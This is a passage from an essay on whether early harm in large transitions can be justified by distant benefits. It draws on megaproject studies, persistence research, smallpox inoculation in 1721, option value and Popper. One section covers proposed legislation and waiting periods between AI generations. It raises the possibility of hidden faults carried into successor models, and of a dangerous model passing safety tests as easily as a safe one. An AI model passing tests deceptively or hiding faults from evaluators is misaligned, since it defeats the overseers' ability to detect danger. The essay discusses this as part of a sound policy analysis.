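A better objection is that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein mostly measured benefits by traffic or power output in a project's first year. A railway that opens up a poor region may do the most good twenty years later. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, complains that the test leaves out benefits over a project's whole life and its unintended effects. But Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that where later figures exist, projects that disappoint in their first year usually go on disappointing. Flyvbjerg also cites a review of transport projects, which found that wider economic effects, where there are any,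 typically add 10 to 20 percent to the benefits. Even an extra 20 percent would leave average benefits only 8 percent above the forecast, while costs average 39 percent above theirs.

Ika looked at 161 World Bank projects and found that the hiding hand was more common than its opposite, by a factor of four according to Flyvbjerg. But the opposite appeared in only 3 percent of the projects, so the hiding hand must have fitted only about one in eight. The data also came from project supervisors, who rated a project they remembered on a seven-point scale. Ika counted any score from 4 to 7 as a success, so supervisors answering at random would have reported success 57 percent of the time.

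Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test is too strict in comparing the percentage increases in costs and benefits rather than looking at net benefit. Suppose a road is expected to cost $100 million and bring $300 million in benefits. If costs turn out 20 percent higher and benefits 10 percent higher, net benefit rises from $200 million to $210 million, but the road still counts as evidence against Hirschman. Under a fairer test, more projects might count as having recovered from their difficulties, but benefits would still have fallen short on average.

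Some researchers now try to fit both patterns into one theory. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* describes a Danish Tax Authority project that was a failure at one level and a success at another. The same could be true of a transition that enriches a country but ruins some of its villages.

Hirschman's idea also requires people who are free to improvise. The paper mill's managers could look for other supplies when the bamboo died. Chinese officials in 1959 risked their careers by admitting anything had gone wrong. In a dead zone, there may be nobody left to solve the problems.

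### How effects fade

A benefit that does arrive may not last. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will then persist, such as surviving when it would otherwise have been destroyed. For an attempt like this to do much good over the long run, four things have to be true:

- The better state must be worth much more than the worse one.
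- We must be able to make it noticeably more likely.
- The better state must last once we reach it.
- The worse state would also have lasted if we had done nothing.

People often forget the last condition. If the world would soon have recovered by itself, preventing the damage makes only a short-lived difference.

Tarsney's model includes later events that cancel the effect of what we do. A civilisation we save from one disaster may die in another, or a new one might have replaced it if we hadn't saved it. The rate of such events, r, works like a hazard rate, except that it also covers events that would have improved the outcome without our action. Two other important parameters are p, the amount by which our action raises the chance of the better state, and v, how much more that state is worth each year.

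If humanity stays on Earth and v is constant, the expected benefit is roughly pv/r, so dividing r by ten multiplies the benefit by ten. Tarsney's other model assumes that humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, so the value of civilisation eventually grows with the cube of time. The expected benefit is then roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, and dividing r by ten multiplies it by 10,000.

Tarsney compares spending money on humanity's long-term survival with spending it on people who need help now. The long-term spending does more good only if r is below about one in 100 million a year if humanity stays on Earth, or about one in 10,000 a year if it settles the stars.

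Nobody knows the value of r. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead, and can think of few people who have predicted the effects of their own choices that far ahead. One possible exception is the founder of a family fortune, who may correctly expect heirs many generations later to be rich.

His conclusion also depends on ethical assumptions, since he adopts the total view, gives every possibility a precise probability and maximises expected value. On those assumptions, allowing for uncertainty about r and about space settlement strengthens the case for focusing on the far future. But for someone who thinks r is probably high, most of the expected value comes from a tiny chance that r is very low and the future is enormous. People who won't base their decisions on such small chances may therefore reject his conclusion.

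Most societies that go through a transition would probably have reached the same position without it long before space settlement could matter. Suppose a harsh programme of industrialisation makes a country richer. Any deaths from starvation it causes are permanent, but the gain may not last. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that war or bad government destroys the gain, and a 3 percent chance that the country would have become just as rich by gentler means. The gain then lasts 25 years on average, instead of the 100 years we would get by considering only the first risk.

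### Do distant events still shape the present?

Some economists have tried to measure how long effects last by comparing places with different histories, and these *persistence studies* often find effects that have lasted for centuries. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced communities in part of the Andes to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. In a 2010 study, Melissa Dell compared districts just inside and outside that area. She found that households inside it consumed about 25 percent less and that more of their children had stunted growth. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors suffered most from slave raids trust other people less today.

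If such results are right, r can be very low, at least for some kinds of damage. But in 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many persistence studies greatly overstate how certain their results are, because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons.

Suppose a researcher studies 100 towns in ten valleys and finds that towns with a medieval market are richer now. By the usual calculation, the probability that a pattern this strong would arise by chance is less than one in 5,000. But if every town in a valley has nearly the same history and the same income, the researcher effectively has ten observations instead of 100. The margin of error is then about three times as large, and that probability rises to more than one in five.

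Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical event with random numbers that were similar in neighbouring places. The random numbers often explained modern differences between places better than the event did. He also replaced the modern outcome with random numbers, and found that the historical event could still seem to explain them.

The past may still have lasting effects. Researchers can guard against the problem by comparing places close to an old boundary, as Dell did, because these places share much of their soil and climate. They may still differ in other ways. Given Kelly's criticism, anyone who cites these studies to argue that a transition's benefits will last for centuries should first check whether the studies pass his tests.

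Even a reliable persistence study can show only that an effect lasted, not that anyone could have predicted it. The Spanish officials who set up the forced labour to get silver could not have known how it would affect the height of Peruvian children four centuries later. In both examples, the harm also outlived the policy that caused it, so someone who expects a transition's benefits to persist should consider that its damage may persist too.

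### Better machines and better lives

Planners usually expect too much of dams and railways, but most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a large survey in late 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

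Cotra (2026) describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best measured figure at the time was about five hours. By early March it was already about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error.

A few people overestimated AI progress. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Their forecast was still closer than most.

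Todd's review does not show that people are also underestimating how much good AI will do. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right, although many of them were badly wrong about mathematics. AI became far more capable than they expected without changing most people's lives any sooner than they had predicted.

Todd's evidence also covers only 18 months, and many of the errors probably had the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, many of those forecasts turned out too low. Errors that share a cause are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a long series of unrelated mistakes would be. And if people do underestimate what AI will be able to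 do, they may underestimate its harms as well as its benefits.

Welfare is harder to forecast than capability because so much can happen between a new capability and its effect on people's lives. Suppose AI designs an excellent malaria vaccine next year, as forecast. Whether a child is alive in 2050 because of it will depend on who pays for the vaccine, whether there is a clinic near her village and whether the parasite becomes resistant. It will also depend on whether other researchers would have found an equally good vaccine in 2035.

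## What evidence could justify accepting a dead zone?

Forecasts of distant benefits are very unreliable, but it is also hard to judge a transition by starting it and watching the early results. Until the improvement begins, a transition that gets worse before it gets better looks just like one that only gets worse. Output fell in both Poland and Russia after they freed their prices, but only Poland soon recovered.

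### Telling a dip from a decline

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, implies that evidence should change our minds only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose all transitions of some kind bring early harm, and 20 out of every 100 eventually pay off. Early harm appears whether or not a transition pays off, so seeing it leaves the chance of a payoff at 20 percent.

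Suppose that an early sign, or marker, appears in 60 percent of the transitions whose later benefits will outweigh their early harm, and in 10 percent of the others. For an industrialisation programme, the marker might be that the new factories can export without subsidies by the third year.

| What people observe | Transitions that will pay off | Transitions that won't | Chance of a payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
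| Early harm | 20 | 80 | 20 percent |
| Early harm and the marker | 12 | 8 | 60 percent |
| Early harm without the marker | 8 | 72 | 10 percent |

The marker is six times as likely to appear if the payoff is coming as if it isn't, so seeing it raises the chance of a payoff from 20 to 60 percent. If the third year passes without the marker, the chance falls from 20 to 10 percent, and an advocate who would have cited the marker as evidence for the transition has to accept its absence as evidence against it. Harm can also count against a transition if it is worse than the planners predicted. If a famine of a certain size is twice as likely in a transition that will fail as in one that will pay off, it lowers the chance of a payoff from 20 to 11 percent.

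Advocates need to name their markers in advance, because almost any transition will show some good result after three years. Suppose there are ten possible markers, unrelated to one another and each as informative as the one in the table. A transition that is going to fail still has about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one of them. If advocates wait to see which marker appears and then announce it, that marker should raise the estimated chance of a payoff only from 20 to about 28 percent.

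Somebody independent also has to check the markers. In 1958, local leaders in China were under pressure to report record harvests whether or not the grain existed, so their reports were nearly worthless as evidence. The factor of six should ideally come from data on many similar transitions, but the largest transitions have few or no precedents, so it has to be a guess. If the true factor is two, the marker raises the chance to only 33 percent.

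### Smallpox in Boston

People have sometimes accepted early harm on good evidence. When smallpox broke out in Boston in 1721, the minister Cotton Mather urged the town's doctors to try inoculation, which meant putting pus from a smallpox patient into a cut in a healthy person's skin. The person usually had a mild case and was immune afterwards. Mather had learned of it from Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave, and had later read similar reports from Turkey. Mass Moments' *Dr. Boylston Experiments with Smallpox Inoculation* recounts that only one doctor, Zabdiel Boylston, agreed to try. In June he inoculated his own son and two people he enslaved. Opponents wanted him charged with murder if the experiment failed, and someone firebombed Mather's house. The town's elected officials banned the practice, but people still went to Boylston.

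*Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* (Arthur Boylston and Williams, 2008) gives Zabdiel Boylston's figures alongside those that James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, collected in England.

| | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, natural smallpox | 844 | 4,915 | 14.7 percent |
| Boston, inoculated | 6 | 276 | 2.1 percent |
| England, natural smallpox | 2,848 | 19,303 | 12.9 percent |
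| England, inoculated | 13 | 611 | 2.1 percent |

Natural smallpox was therefore about seven times as deadly as inoculation in Boston, and about six times as deadly in England. Only six inoculated people died in Boston, so the true ratio there could be anywhere from about 3 to 15.

But a healthy person who refused inoculation might never catch smallpox, so the choice wasn't between two kinds of the disease. A critic made this point in a Boston newspaper in December 1721. The National Humanities Center's *Vaccinate for Smallpox?* reprints his letter, along with Mather's answer that a man whose neighbour's house is on fire, an inch and a half away, should not sit still because his own isn't burning yet. Judging by the counts, inoculation was safer for anyone whose chance of catching smallpox was above about 15 percent. That year about 6,000 of Boston's 10,500 residents caught it, and some of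 the others must have been already immune after the 1702 epidemic. In a quiet year refusing could be safer, and most New England towns relied on quarantine and allowed inoculation only during epidemics.

Opponents also complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, so their patients were healthier to begin with. This was a good objection, but even if natural smallpox killed such healthy people at only half the usual rate, it would still have been more than three times as deadly as inoculation.

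Few transitions defended by their later benefits have produced evidence this good. It was good partly because the results were easy to count. Jurin recorded only whether each patient lived or died, to avoid arguments about how ill they had been. Boston ordered a house-by-house count of the sick and the dead, so people did not have to take the inoculators' word for how dangerous natural smallpox was. The inoculators sometimes explained away bad news. In October a letter to a newspaper, probably by Mather, said that the one patient who had died had already caught smallpox naturally. That may have been true, but a full count of deaths did not depend on anyone's opinion about it.

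Boylston also expanded gradually, from three patients in June to more than sixty by the end of October. Each had recovered or died within weeks, so he could have stopped if several had died. Numbers this small can reveal only large differences in risk. Thomas Nettleton, a Yorkshire doctor, reported no deaths among about sixty people he had inoculated, while nearly a fifth of the people with natural smallpox in his figures had died. If inoculation had been just as deadly, the chance of all sixty surviving would have been about four in a million, so his results were strong evidence that inoculation was safer than smallpox. They were weak evidence that it was safe, because even with a 2 percent risk of death, the chance of all sixty surviving would have been nearly 30 percent.

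Finally, the people who took the risk mostly received the benefit. There were exceptions, including Boylston's first three patients, a child and two enslaved people who were in no position to refuse. Inoculated people could also infect their neighbours, and one critic asked who would answer for any resulting deaths. The table doesn't show this harm, because those deaths would be counted as deaths from natural smallpox.

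A later dispute was about how to weigh the risk. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculating everyone would add three years to life expectancy at birth, then under 27 years, even if the procedure killed one person in 200. Jean d'Alembert, also a mathematician, replied that a longer life on average, at some unknown time in the future, would not tempt someone to risk dying now (Tröhler, 2020, *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*). Where inoculation was voluntary, the two men didn't have to agree because each could decide for himself, but nobody would be free to refuse a dead zone.

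### The value of waiting

Boylston's patients had to decide quickly because people around them were already dying. When a danger is less pressing, it can be worth waiting to learn more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why waiting matters for irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on a wilderness. People cannot get the wilderness back once they build, so waiting keeps both options open.

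The *option value* of a choice is what we gain by keeping it open until we know more. The OECD uses Arrow and Fisher's more specific term, *quasi-option value*, for the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises when the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the idea to later work on business investment, where a firm that can't get its money back from a factory may do well to wait and see how the market develops before building one.

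Suppose a transition has an even chance of bringing a benefit of 100 or a loss of 80. Acting now is worth 10 on average, so someone who maximises expected value and must decide today should go ahead. But suppose we could wait a few years, lose 5 from the delay, and learn which outcome to expect. We would then go ahead only if we expected the benefit. We would gain 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, and lose 5 either way, so waiting is worth 45 on average. Waiting would be better than acting now as long as the loss from delay was less than 40. This argument does not assume caution about risk, so advocates who rely on expected value have to accept it.

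The information is rarely perfect, so the next table shows the value of waiting for a test that is right only some of the time, whichever outcome is coming.

| What waiting provides | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Certain knowledge | 45 | 10 |
| A test that is right 80 percent of the time | 27 | 10 |
| A test that is right 60 percent of the time | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |

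A mediocre test is still well worth waiting for, but a very poor one isn't. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher were considering cases in which information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds on the land, which they call "independent learning". But people often learn only by trying something. If every doctor had waited to find out whether inoculation was safe, none of them would ever have known. In such cases, a small trial can provide the information without committing everyone.

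Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If everyone who caught smallpox in Boston in 1721 had been inoculated beforehand, and had died at the same rate as those who were inoculated, about 120 of them would have died instead of 844. Most Bostonians had sensible reasons to hesitate in June, but many of them died because they waited.

### Reform in pieces

Karl Popper had made a similar argument about politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian planners, who want to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with *piecemeal* reformers, who change one institution at a time, for example by introducing health insurance. A piecemeal reform that goes wrong does limited damage, and people can usually tell what caused the problem and correct it. If a government changes farming, industry, schools and courts all at once and people start to go hungry, it is much harder to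 tell which change was responsible.

Popper also thought that utopian planners tend to destroy the evidence they need. Rebuilding a society will inconvenience many people for a long time, so the planners have to ignore many complaints. They may then miss the ones that would have shown the plan was failing. Mao's treatment of Peng Dehuai's letter, fourteen years after Popper's book came out, is a good example.

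One reply is that some changes can't be made in pieces. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one morning in September 1967, because switching some vehicles before others would have been dangerous. Another is that going slowly can be unjust to the people who have to wait. Pennsylvania passed a law for the gradual abolition of slavery in 1780. It freed nobody who was already enslaved, and children born to enslaved mothers after that date had to serve their mothers' owners until they were 28. Immediate abolition would have been much better, even though it would have been a much larger change.

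Both replies are right, but neither gives much support to someone who defends a dead zone. Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right, so Swedes knew the system worked, and they could have switched back. Abolition ended a great harm to the people suffering it, instead of imposing one on them for somebody else's benefit. A change that has to happen all at once needs better evidence beforehand, because there will be no chance to learn from its first stage.

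### Waits between generations of AI

Dario Amodei has proposed something like piecemeal reform for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

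He also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a hidden fault in one generation could affect the next, and a wait gives people time to find it first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended).

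These waits would not slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes. Both fall far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

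However, even a 60-day delay could be very valuable if tests during that time would expose a dangerous model and someone would then hold it back. If a dangerous model would pass the tests as easily as a safe one, passing them is no evidence of safety, however long the wait. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn how to make a superintelligence safe with high confidence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

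Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can see the edge, but less so if tests can reveal it in time, and their underlying disagreement is about whether tests can do this.

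Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Delay also matters to him personally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could rely on that promise more if the company said in advance exactly which test results would make it stop.

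### What a dead zone would require

All these methods depend on people who can observe the results and change course, and a dead zone leaves no such people. During the empty thousand years of path B, nobody would be there to look for markers or to call off the transition if the markers failed to appear, so any evidence that the transition will work has to exist before it begins.

Much of what people know about safety comes from failures. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold over the last 50 years, and says the industry learned a great deal from crashes. But after every crash there were still other planes, and engineers on the ground to improve them.

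Without experience, people have to rely on calculation, and Nielsen gives one example where the calculation was right and one where it was wrong. In 1946 physicists considered whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and they correctly concluded that it couldn't. In 1954 the designers of an American bomb called Castle Bravo expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would do nothing. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers survived and could find their mistake, but nobody would have been left to correct the physicists if they had been wrong about the atmosphere.

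Before a dead zone began, its advocates would need good evidence for each of the following:

- Nothing less harmful would lead to the same future.
- The dead zone itself helps to bring that future about, by a mechanism people have seen at work.
- Life worth living will reliably start again.
- The benefit will last long enough to outweigh the loss.
- The people who decide have legitimate authority to do so.

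The first requirement covers undiscovered routes as well as known ones. If there is a 5 percent chance each decade that someone discovers a gentler way to reach the same future, the chance over a century is about 40 percent. An advocate would therefore have to explain why the decision can't wait a hundred years, which is short compared with a thousand-year gap.

The second requirement is hard to meet because it is usually unclear what the empty interval contributes. In the Boston case, people had seen mild infections protect against severe ones, first in Africa and Turkey and then in Boston itself. On path B, the benefit comes from the 800 billion people who live after the gap. If machines can create those people a thousand years from now, they can presumably do so now, while humans are still alive to repair the machines and look after the first children. An advocate would have to show that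 the future is better because everyone died first. If the deaths did produce the benefit, they would be a means to it, which would make them even harder to justify.

For the restart, engineers would have to show that machines can sit idle for a thousand years and then work. A 99 percent chance of lasting that long requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 a year. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, they would need about 300,000 machine-years of testing without a failure, for example 30,000 machines running for ten years. Even with no failures, the test would provide little evidence about faults that appear only after centuries, or about an accident that destroys every machine at once. It is somewhat encouraging that a date palm seed about 2,000 years old sprouted in Israel in 2005, but it sprouted only because archaeologists had dug it up decades earlier and someone planted it.

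Even a successful restart would not guarantee a lasting benefit. Nielsen argues that any civilisation has to protect itself from new technologies repeatedly. If machines replaced us, they would have to worry about still more powerful successors. The hope that all the danger comes before the dead zone is therefore doubtful, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such periods to support it.

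Being 90 percent sure that these four factual claims are all true would require being more than 97 percent sure of each, if they are independent. Even evidence that strong would not give anyone the right to act on it. Apart from the question of consent, the people harmed by a dead zone could not hold its planners to account afterward. A government that causes a famine may lose power or face a trial, and the survivors can publish what it did. The planners of a dead zone would have to answer for their decision beforehand, by publishing their evidence, letting independent critics look for mistakes in it and accepting a refusal. It is hard to imagine any present government or company having the authority to make such a decision for the whole world.

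### If every alternative were worse

The case for accepting a dead zone is strongest when something worse will happen otherwise. Suppose astronomers discover a wandering planet that will hit the Earth in thirty years, and nobody can deflect it or escape. People will never exist again unless engineers build a vault in the outer solar system, where machines will wait a thousand years for the debris to clear and then raise a new generation from frozen embryos.

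Most people would probably want to build the vault. The baseline is permanent emptiness rather than the long future of path A, so even a 10 percent chance of success might justify building it. Benatar would still object to creating the new people at all, and others might doubt that children raised by machines would have good lives. But building the vault would break no constraint against killing, because the people on Earth will die whether or not it is built. The dead zone is coming either way, and observatories all over the world could check this by tracking the planet's path.

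Choosing to cause a dead zone is very different. Suppose a group believes that a coming war will destroy humanity forever, and wants to kill everyone painlessly first so that the vault can start again on an undamaged planet. Even ignoring the lives of everyone killed, the plan makes a good future more likely only if the vault's chance of success is higher than humanity's chance of surviving without the plan. If the vault has a 30 percent chance, the group must be more than 70 percent sure that humanity is doomed.

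It is very hard to see how experts could know that a danger to humanity is unavoidable. Suppose that only one in a thousand such dangers is unavoidable, and that experts can tell which ones are with 99 percent accuracy. Out of 100,000 dangers, they would correctly identify 99 of the 100 unavoidable ones, but they would also wrongly judge 999 avoidable ones to be hopeless. When they announced that humanity was doomed, they would have only about a 9 percent chance of being right. Real experts can't show that they are anything like 99 percent accurate, because humanity has survived every danger so far.

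The group could also build the vault without killing anyone, and program the machines to start only if they detected no living humans for a century. Suppose the group is right that humanity has a 70 percent chance of being destroyed, and the vault would also work 30 percent of the time after a war. Humanity then has a 30 percent chance of surviving, and there is a 21 percent chance that it dies out and the vault succeeds. The chance that either happens is 51 percent, compared with 30 percent if the group kills everyone.

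Killing everyone could give a better chance only if the war, unlike the killing, would also destroy the vault or make it much less likely to work. The group would have to know that the war was coming, that no hiding place in the solar system would be safe from it, and that nobody could prevent it. People who knew that much about a future war would have an excellent chance of stopping it.
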